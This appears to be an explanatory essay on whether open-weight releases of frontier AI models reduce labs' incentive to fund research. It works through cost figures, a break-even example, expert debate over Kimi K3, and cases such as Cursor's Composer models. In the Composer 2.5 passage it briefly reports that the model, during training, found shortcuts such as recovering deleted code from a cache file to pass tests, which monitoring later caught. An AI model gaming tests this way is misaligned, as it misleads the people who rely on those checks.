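# Open release of frontier AI models and the incentive to invest in research

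## What a model costs to build and run, and what a lab can publish

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, software code and other output by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and only a few companies can afford to build them. Some of those companies keep their models on servers they control and sell access. Others put the finished model on the internet, where anyone can download it, adapt it and resell it, usually without paying anything toward the research that produced it. Whether that practice gives companies less reason to fund such research depends on what a model costs, who bears each cost, and which parts of the model a company gives away.

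A model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, and they are set during training. In pre-training, a cluster of specialized chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) processes an enormous body of text in batches, and software adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Post-training then uses smaller and more selective material, along with trial and error on tasks that a program or another model scores, to teach the model to follow instructions. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the model is a file. Copying that file costs almost nothing, but using it to answer questions takes computing time for each answer.

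### The final training run and the research before it

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its training at 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chip. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) took 2.664 million GPU-hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million.

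The number covers only the chip rental for one successful training run, though commentators repeated it as the cost of developing a near-frontier model from nothing. DeepSeek said in the same passage that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment retrains a model with one component removed to see whether that component helped.) The calculation only multiplies chip-hours by rent, so it leaves out salaries and data purchases. It also excludes the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a separate reasoning model. The company distilled some of V3's ability from R1 by training V3 on R1's outputs.

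In *Olmo 3* (2025), researchers at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) cited DeepSeek's figure when explaining why they would report elapsed time for their model instead of a single dollar amount. Such amounts omit work like choosing the learning rate (how far each correction moves the weights). For one stage of post-training, the Ai2 team did this by running four candidates side by side, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That took about 37,000 GPU-hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's post-training, though the two projects differ in too many ways for a close comparison. The Ai2 schedule also mostly reflects a team applying a recipe it had already worked out.

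Few companies disclose how much the research adds to the cost. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to reveal what they spent on computing for research when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those budgets with the cost of training the models that the two companies released. They calculated each model's training cost by dividing the estimated number of arithmetic operations by the speed that chips achieve in practice, then multiplying the resulting hours by a rental price. They also compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI from the research institute Epoch AI.

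| Company | Period | Spending on research computing, final runs included | Share that went to final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, tests of ideas, and models that were never released. These estimates are very uncertain. Chips might run at 15 to 35 percent of their nominal speed in pre-training, and the final runs' share of MiniMax's spending drops to about 12 percent if its video models are not counted among them. Still, Denain and Wu found that final runs made up a minority of spending at all three companies. If DeepSeek divided its computing in similar proportions, its $5.6 million run would imply between $25 million and $58 million of research computing.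 That range is only an illustration, since the percentages describe a company's output over a year and V3 was a single model.

Computing is also only part of the cost. Awesome Capital's *Compute Costs More Than Talent in AI* (2026) reproduces an Epoch AI breakdown of spending by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic spent an estimated $9.7 billion in 2025, with $6.8 billion going to computing of all kinds and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. Computing also made up more than half of total spending at MiniMax and Z.ai. Research spending, including salaries and failed experiments, is a fixed cost. The company pays it before it has any customers, and the amount is the same regardless of how many people use the result.

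### Serving customers

Serving costs grow with use. Each request occupies chips, briefly for a short task and for hours for a long one. Whoever runs the model pays for that, whether it is the developer or someone who downloaded the weights. The margin is the revenue left after serving costs, and a developer that depends on sales of its model has to recover its research spending from that margin. Prices are usually set per token. In autumn 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, and a fifth of those prices for Sonnet 5.5, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra.

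OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Another Epoch AI estimate puts its research computing at about $5 billion, including some $500 million for final training runs. If both estimates are right, a little under $2 billion was left for serving models to users. Anthropic also spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that most of it went to research and training. OpenAI's cloud spending rose to $16.3 billion that year, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the company's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion.

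The best numbers for 2026 come from Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing, but they combine serving costs with other computing costs. Sacra reports that the company took in $16.956 billion in the third quarter and booked $9.863 billion of compute and infrastructure expense, a difference of about $7.1 billion. The margin on serving must be larger, because the expense also covers computing that served no customer, but outsiders can't tell how much larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) compares that figure, which covers the first half of the year, with revenue of $16.286 billion. Serving costs can also change for reasons that have little to do with the model. Anthropic attributed a thinner operating margin in the third quarter mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

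A developer can let others sell its model and still earn money from it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their cloud customers under contract, and Epoch AI cites reporting that Anthropic gives them around half of its gross margin on those sales. A host that downloads a published model often owes the developer nothing, because it has to pay only if the license requires it.

### The parts of a release

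A company that publishes a model can hand over some pieces and withhold others, and each piece spares the recipient a different cost.

Of the things a lab can publish, the weights save a recipient the most work. With the weights and the inference code, a comparatively short program that loads them and computes answers, a recipient can run the model on its own or rented machines, study it, and sell access to it. It can also fine-tune the model, or continue training it on its own data, for a small fraction of the original cost. Sacra reports that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese lab Moonshot AI had published, and that the American host Fireworks sells access to the later Kimi K3. Neither company had to repeat Moonshot's research or training runs.

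They do have to pay for serving, which takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. In Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score on a common capability index, and the best that fits on one GPU scored twenty-three points below.

A recipient needs the training code (the software that ran the training) and the training data to learn how a lab produced a model's weights, because the weights alone do not show this. A recipient with both can reproduce the model from scratch, change any stage of the training process, or check what text went in. Reproducing the model requires paying for a full training run, so the code and data are most valuable to researchers and to companies planning their own models.

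A technical report shares knowledge rather than software. DeepSeek's report on V3 contains the equations for a memory-saving form of attention (the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it), a method for training very large models with low-precision arithmetic, and the results of experiments on which design choices helped. A rival that learns from it must still pay for its own final run but can skip some of the trial and error, which is the bigger expense in the estimates above. Denain and Wu infer that where exploration takes most of the budget, a competitor who learns what worked could repeat the result for a fraction of the cost. Their data on three companies do not settle whether followers save this way, because final runs took a high share of MiniMax's spending, which fits the idea, but a low share of Z.ai's, which does not.

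Many products now also wrap the model in an agent, a program that lets it carry out a task over many steps. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code reads a software project, edits files, runs tests and returns the changes for review. The agent's code contains the standing instructions, the connections to tools and the loop that feeds results back to the model. A company can publish this code while keeping the model's weights private. Someone who obtains the code can use it with a different model and save a good deal of engineering work, but doesn't gain any of the original model's ability.

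### Open weights, open source and licenses

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, uses "open weights" for models that anyone can download and run, and "open source" for those that come with training data and code as well. People often call both kinds "open source", which blurs a difference that matters for cost. In ordinary software, programmers read and edit source code, which a machine turns into the program that users run. Weights resemble that program, because anyone who has them can run the model, and even modify it by fine-tuning, without seeing what produced it. Customers can reach a closed model only through the products or paid interface of its developer or licensed partners.

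The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for at least a recipe for the data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that supplied one. In an intermediate case, the chipmaker Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models. Lambert's *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) recommends treating openness as a gradient that also accounts for the license and the cost of running the model.

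The license governs what a recipient may do with the file. Permissive software licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow use, modification and resale as long as the notice stays attached. Custom licenses can add conditions, such as requiring a separate agreement from businesses above a certain revenue. Moonshot sets that threshold at $20 million for hosts of Kimi K3. A developer can also require products to display the model's name, or forbid particular uses. Lambert observes that the branding rules have largely failed and that courts have yet to test many of these terms. The revenue threshold matters most for research funding because it can give the developer a share of a host's earnings.

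### Who publishes what in December 2026

Closed models lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared publicly available models on December 3, 2026, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model, scored highest at 368. OpenAI's main GPT models and Google's Gemini are also closed. The highest-scoring open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337, whose weights were released on November 4. The highest-scoring American open-weight model was Amazon Ergo at 323. Amazon had released its weights two days before the comparison. Raschka puts Kimi about three months and Ergo about six months behind the closed frontier.

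OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 and Google publishes those of its Gemma series, but both keep their strongest models closed. Meta offers the weights of Muse Spark Open under a custom license. Many of the other prominent open-weight developers are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen models, Z.ai with GLM-5.3, and MiniMax with M3.

Releases that include data and training code mostly come from outside this group. Lambert lists Olmo from Ai2, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and SmolLM from Hugging Face, which hosts most public model files. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

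## The argument that publishing a model reduces research investment

A host can often sell another company's model without helping to pay for the research behind it. The argument that this leads to less research has four premises:

1. Research is a fixed cost, which a lab recovers from later margins.
2. Publishing the weights lets other companies supply the same capability without paying that cost.
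3. When those companies start selling, competition pushes the price toward serving cost.
4. Labs and their investors then expect to earn less from the next model, so they spend less on developing it.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, and critics dispute different ones. Some doubt that the copies are good enough to take much business. Others accept that prices fall but expect labs to sell so much more that their total earnings do not fall.

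In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, published in Stratechery in July 2026, the business analyst Ben Thompson described how prices are set when several companies sell the same thing. In his example, three suppliers can each make ten units, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 per unit, and buyers want 25 units at a price of $20. The price settles at about $20, because buyers need some of the third supplier's output and it won't sell below cost. The first supplier earns $10 on each unit, the second earns $5, and the third earns nothing. None of them can raise the price to recover past research spending, because buyers would go elsewhere. If the third supplier has research bills or debts, it eventually goes bankrupt.

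A host running downloaded weights has serving costs but no research costs to recover. The lab that built the model can still earn something after hosts arrive if it serves the model more cheaply than they do. This is why, in the third premise, prices move toward serving cost but don't fall all the way to it. Thompson thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably have among the lowest costs per unit of frontier-quality output, so they would still be able to earn something.

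Hosts do have some costs of entry. Running the most capable version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes a cluster of Nvidia chips worth several million dollars, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026). That is small next to a research budget in the billions, and cloud companies already own such clusters. Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, said in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that by publishing the weights, the company could reach customers through capacity that others had already paid for.

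### A worked example

Suppose a lab spends $3 billion to develop a model and sells it for 12 months before a successor replaces it. The lab earns a margin of $400 million a month until equivalent products go on sale, and $100 million a month after that. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores interest.

| When equivalents go on sale | Months at $400 million | Months at $100 million | Total margin | Profit after research |
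| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 12 | 0 | $4.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| After month 4 | 4 | 8 | $2.4 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| At launch, because the lab publishes the weights | 0 | 12 | $1.2 billion | −$1.8 billion |

The lab earns $1.2 billion even if it never has the market to itself, and each month of exclusivity adds $300 million. It needs $1.8 billion on top of the $1.2 billion to recover its research cost, so it breaks even with six months of exclusivity.

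In general, the break-even period is the research cost minus what the lab would earn with no exclusivity, divided by the difference between its monthly margins with and without exclusivity. The period is sensitive to the margin that survives competition. If that margin were zero, the lab would need seven and a half exclusive months. At $200 million a month it would need three, and at $250 million it would recover the $3 billion without any. If the research cost were $4 billion and the margins were the original ones, the break-even period would rise to a little over nine months.

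If the lab loses exclusivity early, it still keeps selling the model, because the $3 billion is already spent and $100 million a month is better than nothing. The loss affects its decision about the next model, which depends on what it expects. Suppose the lab sees an even chance that a rival will match the next model after month 4, and assumes that otherwise nobody will. Its expected margin is $3.6 billion, so a second $3 billion project looks worthwhile. If the chance of a match rises above 75 percent, the expected margin falls below $3 billion and the project no longer pays. The lab might then cancel it or, more likely, look for a cheaper one.

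The comparison also depends on what would have happened without publication. Publishing at launch costs the lab $3.6 billion if nobody would ever have matched the model otherwise, but only $1.2 billion if rivals would have matched it after month 4 anyway. An estimate of the loss that ignores how fast rivals catch up on their own will therefore be too high, possibly by a lot.

### Harm to the publisher and harm to its rivals

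The argument comes in two versions, which differ in whose earnings fall.

In one version of the argument, a lab reduces its own returns by publishing. Suppose the lab in the example expects rivals to match its model after month 8. If it keeps the weights private, it earns $3.6 billion and makes a profit of $600 million. If it publishes at launch, it earns $1.2 billion from the model, so publishing makes sense only if it brings in at least $2.4 billion some other way. A lab with no such income can keep its weights private. This limits the harm to research, because the labs that would lose the most from publishing are the least likely to do it. A government requirement that every lab publish could still reduce research across the industry.

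In the other version, a lab that publishes a model reduces its rivals' returns. The first lab keeps its weights private, but after month 4 a second lab publishes a model that is just as good. The first lab earns $2.4 billion instead of $3.6 billion, and its $600 million profit becomes a $600 million loss. It can't stop the second lab from publishing, and no decision about its own weights would prevent the loss. It can reduce the loss by cutting its serving costs, releasing a better model sooner, or building products that customers are reluctant to leave, as Thompson says has happened with the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

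The second lab has little reason to take this damage into account, particularly if it is a follower that could not have sold much anyway. If a closed version of its model would have earned $20 million a month, giving the model away costs it at most $160 million over the remaining eight months, while the leader loses $1.2 billion. Dean Ball, whose version of the argument appears below, described the Chinese labs in roughly these terms. He thought they published partly out of ideology and partly because they were behind and knew few customers would pay for a sub-frontier Chinese model.

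The leader would have lost some of that $1.2 billion even if the follower had kept its weights private and sold access, because the leader would still have had a new competitor. Publication adds to the loss because the leader then competes with every host that runs the model, rather than with one more seller that has to pay for its own research. Lambert made the same qualification about Kimi K3 in an essay of that name in his newsletter, Interconnects. He wrote that if China had equally strong models but kept them closed, many of the effects he described would land somewhere in the middle.

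### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the incentive problem in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), well before anyone was selling large language models. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and the recently founded OpenAI had made openness part of its brand. Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and promptly publishing algorithms and ideas. He was not writing about published weights, so his conclusions may not fully apply to them.

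Bostrom thought it fairly clear that, in the short term, making software and ideas free spreads them faster, since any number of people can use them at once. Over a period long enough for new research, he also had to consider how openness affects the incentive to fund it. He began with a change in the law or in professional norms that pushes all developers to be more open. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have held that the high profits of a temporary monopoly harm buyers today but pay for inventions that benefit them later. If the change removed those profits, it could therefore slow AI development.

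Bostrom also listed reasons for a company to keep doing research under a rule favoring openness. Doing original research keeps its staff able to understand and use other people's work. Copying takes time and effort, so the originator gets a head start even when it publishes everything. The originator may also own something that the invention makes more valuable. For example, a mining company that finds a way to reach difficult ore profits from its own deposits even if competitors copy the technique. Researchers also like employers that let them publish, because publications build their reputations. In addition, openness saves companies money by sparing them patent disputes and duplicated work. Bostrom concluded that there may be no general answer to whether such a rule would help or hinder technical progress.

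Publishing a model's weights weakens at least one of those incentives. The originator of an idea gets a head start because competitors that read about it still have to build a working system. A host that downloads the weights already has the working system and needs only the hardware and some engineering to run it.

Bostrom considered a single lab's decision separately and viewed it more favorably. He supposed that a lab chose, perhaps for altruistic reasons, to be more open than was in its commercial interest. He also assumed that the money it gave up would otherwise have gone to consumption with no effect on technology, so the lab's sacrifice would take nothing away from research. That assumption is reasonable for a philanthropist, but not for a company that funds its next model from the margin on its current one. For such a company, it leaves out the loss that the self-harm version of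 the argument describes.

Even a developer that doesn't need to profit from its research could reduce rivals' investment by giving the results away. Bostrom cited a 2003 growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which a philanthropist pays for innovations and gives them away. For some parameter values, the free innovations crowd out a disproportionate amount of commercial innovation, and economic growth falls. The model shows that this effect is possible, but not whether the AI industry resembles the cases where it occurs. Bostrom also noted that the model has critics.

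He still found it plausible that a philanthropic funder would speed up progress more by working openly, provided the research concerned theory or methods of production rather than a particular product that competes directly with commercial ones. A technical report on a new training method fits that condition fairly well, but the frontier weights released alongside it are much closer to the kind of product he excluded.

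### Ball and Lambert on Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. Scientific American reported that, on Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but below Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5. K3 also cost much less than the premium models it was challenging. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) said this raised the question of how long American labs could keep charging top prices.

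Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in a July 17 post about K3 that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex." He said he was surprised that people who want faster AI progress were so excited about them. He also called K3 a very good model and did not think that distillation could explain its performance. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the post in full in *On Kimi K3*.

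Critics objected that making AI widely available is itself a way of speeding it up. Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, argued that Ball's claim holds only if one measures the pace of model development and ignores how quickly people put models to use. Ball narrowed the claim in response, as Chizhik (2026) reported the next day in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*. Ball said that open models spread capable AI about as quickly as closed ones do, and that the slowdown applies to the frontier.

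The narrower claim is that companies invest less in frontier models than they would if no free equivalent were coming. This is hard to test because it could be true even if spending rose every year. Chizhik described the incentive to fund the next training run as evaporating, which goes further than Ball's sentence. In the worked example, the lab loses half of its margin when a rival matches it after month 4, but it still takes in $2.4 billion.

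Ball's word "capex" also means something different from research spending. Capital expenditure buys data centers and chips, which hosts also need to run open models. Semafor argued that K3 was therefore good news for Nvidia's shareholders, but less good for the frontier labs. Open models could thus raise total spending on chips while reducing what labs spend on research. Ball's sentence would then be wrong as written, but the argument about research would be unaffected. Mowshowitz read Ball as talking about the capability of the best models rather than the use of chips, which seems the fairer reading.

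Lambert agreed with Ball's claim in an essay on K3 published within days, writing, "He is right." Lambert thought that strong open models greatly reduce closed labs' margins, which slows investment in two ways. The labs have less profit to reinvest in future models. Investors also lower their estimate of the companies' terminal value, the part of a company's worth that comes from earnings far in the future, which makes later fundraising harder.

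Lower margins and lower valuations can each reduce research investment separately. A lab that loses money can keep expanding its research for years if investors believe that large profits will come eventually, so a fall in its current margin may matter little on its own. A lower valuation reduces how much the lab can raise from those investors. Selling new shares worth 5 percent of a company raises $25 billion at a valuation of $500 billion, but $15 billion at $300 billion. Google and Meta can pay for research out of their other businesses, which should make them less exposed than OpenAI and Anthropic to a fall in either margins or valuation.

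Lambert expected the slowdown to delay the most transformative models, but not to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He did not estimate how large the slowdown would be.

Ball works for OpenAI, which earns its money mainly from closed models and would gain if customers avoided K3. Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, compared him to a taco company warning about the geopolitical risks of a new taco brand. But Ball wrote in 2024 that the United States would almost certainly need to lead in open-source AI, and he supported open-weight models while working in the Trump White House. Mowshowitz considered the post about K3 consistent with what Ball wrote before joining OpenAI.

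Lambert has the opposite interest because he built open Olmo models at Ai2. But he regards the slowdown as good for society, so conceding it does little to weaken his side of the debate. His agreement therefore counts for less than an awkward admission would. He and Ball also reasoned from the same general mechanism, and neither offered data on a lab that had cut its research. Their agreement shows that the argument persuades informed people on both sides of the open-model debate, but it is weak evidence that the effect is large.

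The labs' own conduct is another kind of evidence. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models in July 2026, and noted that closed labs stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of such models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that the labs' chief executives would have little reason to lobby unless they saw a serious competitive threat. This fits the version of the argument in which a lab cannot protect itself from a rival's release and turns to the government instead. But the labs also cite safety, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a developer cannot withdraw published weights or update their safeguards. OpenAI's official position was also milder than Ball's. A spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight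 models was "not an argument against openness."

Mowshowitz accepted that open models reduce the financial reward for innovation, and thought this effect would probably dominate if governments required frontier models to be open. He also saw a straightforward case for the opposite effect, since published models let everyone build on each other's work, and he believed this had been important in the past. Bostrom's point about duplicated effort is similar. If labs waste less money rediscovering what others already know, research spending could fall without slowing progress.

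Thompson disagreed with Ball and Lambert about earnings. He thought the labs' alarm came from a period when training used more chips than serving, so they had to charge very high prices to fund the next training run. He expected training costs to keep soaring but the market for serving models to grow much faster. Once the labs had enough computing capacity, they could charge less per request and make up the difference in volume. In his view, the margin in the worked example would be well above $100 million a month after equivalents arrive. It would have to reach $250 million for the lab to recover its research cost with no exclusive period.

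Thompson identified another way losing customers could hurt research. Whoever serves a model collects data on how people use it, which helps improve the next version. When customers move to a third-party host, the lab that built the model can lose that data as well as the profit margin.

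## What counts as a clone and what it costs

The argument's second premise is that publishing a model's weights lets other companies sell clones of it. A clone gives buyers nearly the same capability as another firm's model, but its maker did not pay the original research cost. Both are matters of degree. Two models can build a simple web application equally well and still differ widely on hard problems, so a product may be a clone for some buyers and not for others. A clone's maker may also avoid all of the research cost or only part of it.

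Whether a product counts as a clone also depends on which model it is compared with. A host that sells Moonshot's Kimi K3 offers an exact clone of Moonshot's own service, but the same product is a clone of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol only if buyers will accept K3 in Sol's place. When K3 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it behind Sol. Mowshowitz thought benchmarks modestly overstated K3's abilities, partly because Moonshot had run all its own tests at the maximum effort setting.

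### Hosts selling an identical copy

A host that downloads K3's weights pays nothing for the research, only for serving and any fee Moonshot's license requires. The copies are close to exact. For *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, Artificial Analysis ran three tests on K3 as sold by eleven companies, including Moonshot, and compared each result with a reference version. The scores ranged from 95 to 101 percent of the reference. Those above 100 are presumably noise, since the weights are the same. Databricks had the lowest score and limited customers to 205,000 tokens of text at a time, while the others accepted about a million.

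A host can also be faster or cheaper than the original service. Moonshot's own service produced about 36 tokens per second, and the fastest host produced 473. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' Japanese page on K3 listed twelve hosts besides Moonshot. Databricks and Fireworks charged the same as Moonshot, $2.31 per million tokens for a typical mix of input and output. The cheapest host, Makora, charged $1.72, about a quarter less.

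None of these hosts had to pay for Moonshot's research, yet several charged at least as much as Moonshot did. Serving K3 may cost nearly as much as they charge, or computing capacity may have been so scarce that they had no need to charge less. The listed prices fit either explanation.

### Research cost, serving cost and tokens per task

Thompson points out in a Stratechery essay that open-weight models spare a seller the cost of research but not the cost of serving, so they are not free, despite the common belief that they are. His example is a company that spends $1 million on research, plus 50 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue.

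In Thompson's example, a seller with $100,000 of revenue lowers its total cost by about 95 percent if it avoids the research, but a seller with $100 million lowers it by only 2 percent. For a given research budget, free weights therefore help a small seller far more than a large one. Research and training took most of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025, so frontier labs do not yet resemble the large seller in this example.

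Thompson also doubted that Chinese models cost less to serve. He thought they looked cheap because OpenAI and Anthropic were short of computing capacity and charged far more than they otherwise would. He objected to comparing prices per token at all, since buyers want an answer and one model may need many more tokens than another to reach it. K3 reportedly used significantly more tokens than Sol.

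At launch, K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while Sol cost $5 and $30. If K3 needs more input and output tokens than Sol for the same task, it loses its price advantage on input at 1.67 times as many tokens (5/3) and on output at twice as many (30/15). The break-even point for the whole task lies between those two ratios.

Suppose Sol completes a task with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. The input costs $0.50 and the output $0.30, for a total of $0.80. The same number of tokens would cost $0.45 on K3, so the two models cost the same when K3 uses 1.78 times as many. If only the output grew, K3 could produce 3.3 times as many output tokens before it cost as much as Sol. But an agent usually rereads its earlier work at each step, so longer output tends to increase the input too.

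In July 2026, Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task of $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for Sol. K3's prices per token were 40 to 50 percent lower than Sol's, but a completed task was only about 10 percent cheaper. If K3's use of input and output tokens was higher by the same proportion, it would have needed between 1.5 and 1.8 times as many tokens as Sol.

OpenAI later cut Sol's listed price to $4 for input and $20 for output. At those prices, K3 loses its price advantage once it uses a third more tokens than Sol, and this break-even point is the same for input and output. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the models at several effort settings, but it uses a later version of the index, whose scores and costs don't match the July ones.

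| Model and effort setting | Index score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 44 | 48,000 | $2.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 44 | 20,000 | $1.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 47 | 29,000 | $1.99 |

K3 matched Sol's score but generated 2.4 times as many tokens and cost 69 percent more per task. Sol's price cut explains only part of the cost gap, because at its launch price Sol's output would still have cost $0.60 per task, compared with $0.72 for K3's.

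The $2.00 is the price for Moonshot's own customers. Makora, the cheapest host, offered K3 at $1.18 per task, the same price as Sol at an equal score. A seller can therefore spend nothing on research and still have no price advantage over the lab it competes with. On long office assignments, K3 was expensive in absolute terms, averaging $10.57 per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

### Cursor's models built on Kimi

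Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the coding company compared several base models on coding knowledge and serving performance, chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and trained it further in two stages. Cursor first continued the model's pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each coding task several times and training adjusts the weights toward the attempts that scored better.

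Cursor had to supply almost everything for this work except the weights. Its researchers prepared the data and built practice environments that closely imitate real sessions in the Cursor product. They also rewarded the model for good communication and penalized it for habits that annoy programmers, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. To measure progress, they assembled a private test from their own engineers' work. The median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two widely used public tests.

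For the next version, Cursor started again from the same Kimi K2.5 weights and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it well enough to pass the program's tests. The model sometimes found shortcuts. In one case it recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file, and Cursor needed monitoring tools to discover this.

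According to Cursor's *Composer* product page, 85 percent of Composer 2.5's computing went into this additional training. Cursor therefore avoided about 15 percent of the computing behind the finished model. These figures don't appear to include experiments. If experiments added the same proportion to Moonshot's computing as to Cursor's, the saving would still be about 15 percent. It would be larger if building a base model takes proportionally more experimentation than extending one, which seems likely. Cursor also avoided the risk of paying for a base model that turned out badly.

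By Cursor's own figures, Composer 2.5 nearly matches some closed models at coding. It scored 79.8 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of software repairs in several programming languages, compared with 80.5 for Opus 4.7 and 77.8 for GPT-5.5. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it tied with Opus at about 69 percent, but GPT-5.5 reached 82.7. Composer's standard version costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens.

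Composer 2.5 is only partly a clone, because Cursor paid for most of the training. But without Moonshot's weights, Cursor would have had to train or license a different base before it could compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot may have received something in return. Willison (2026) reproduces a Moonshot statement that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks under an "authorized commercial partnership", but Moonshot did not give the terms. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, so the free base did not remove its incentive to pay for one of its own.

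### Published designs

A lab that borrows a published design still has to pay for its own final training run. DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 are both mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. A blog post by Digital Applied (2026) reports that K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token and that Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion weights, or 5.5 percent of its total, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

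The computation needed for pre-training grows roughly with the number of active weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so K2 needed about nine-tenths as much as V3. At DeepSeek's chip efficiency and assumed rental price, that would cost nearly $5 million. Whatever Moonshot learned from DeepSeek's report, it still needed a final training run of similar size. Moonshot also had to solve problems of its own, and Digital Applied credits a new training method, MuonClip, with letting it train a model of K2's size without crashes.

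Design ideas travel quickly between labs. In his Interconnects essay on K3, Lambert traced one family of memory-saving attention methods. Researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks in late 2024, building on an earlier design called Mamba. Ai2 used the method in a version of Olmo, Alibaba's Qwen team adopted a related one, and Moonshot built K3 on its own variant. Lambert noted that academic researchers did much of the development. Each of these labs trained its own model, so none of the models was a clone of another.

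### Copied agent code

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code. A routine update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), developers copied the archive across the code-sharing site GitHub within hours. Axios thought the leak let every competitor learn for free how to build such an agent and see unreleased features, but that it wouldn't ruin Anthropic.

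heise's *Claude Code Leak*, an article on the German technology site, describes what followed. Anthropic first had GitHub block thousands of copies, then narrowed its demands to just under a hundred. Meanwhile a developer named Sigrid Jin reportedly used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of the agent in another programming language. The makers of the rewrite, Claw-Code, said that it contained none of Anthropic's files. Whether an AI translation of leaked code infringes copyright was unclear.

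An AI system can produce even an independent rewrite of an agent very quickly, but the rewrite still needs a model to run. Anthropic still earns its margin on every token if users connect a copied agent to Claude, but it loses the whole sale if they connect it to a hosted copy of K3. Copied agent code therefore threatens a closed lab more when strong open-weight models are available to power it. When a company publishes its agent code on purpose, others save the same engineering work without the legal risk.

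### Imitation costs in other industries

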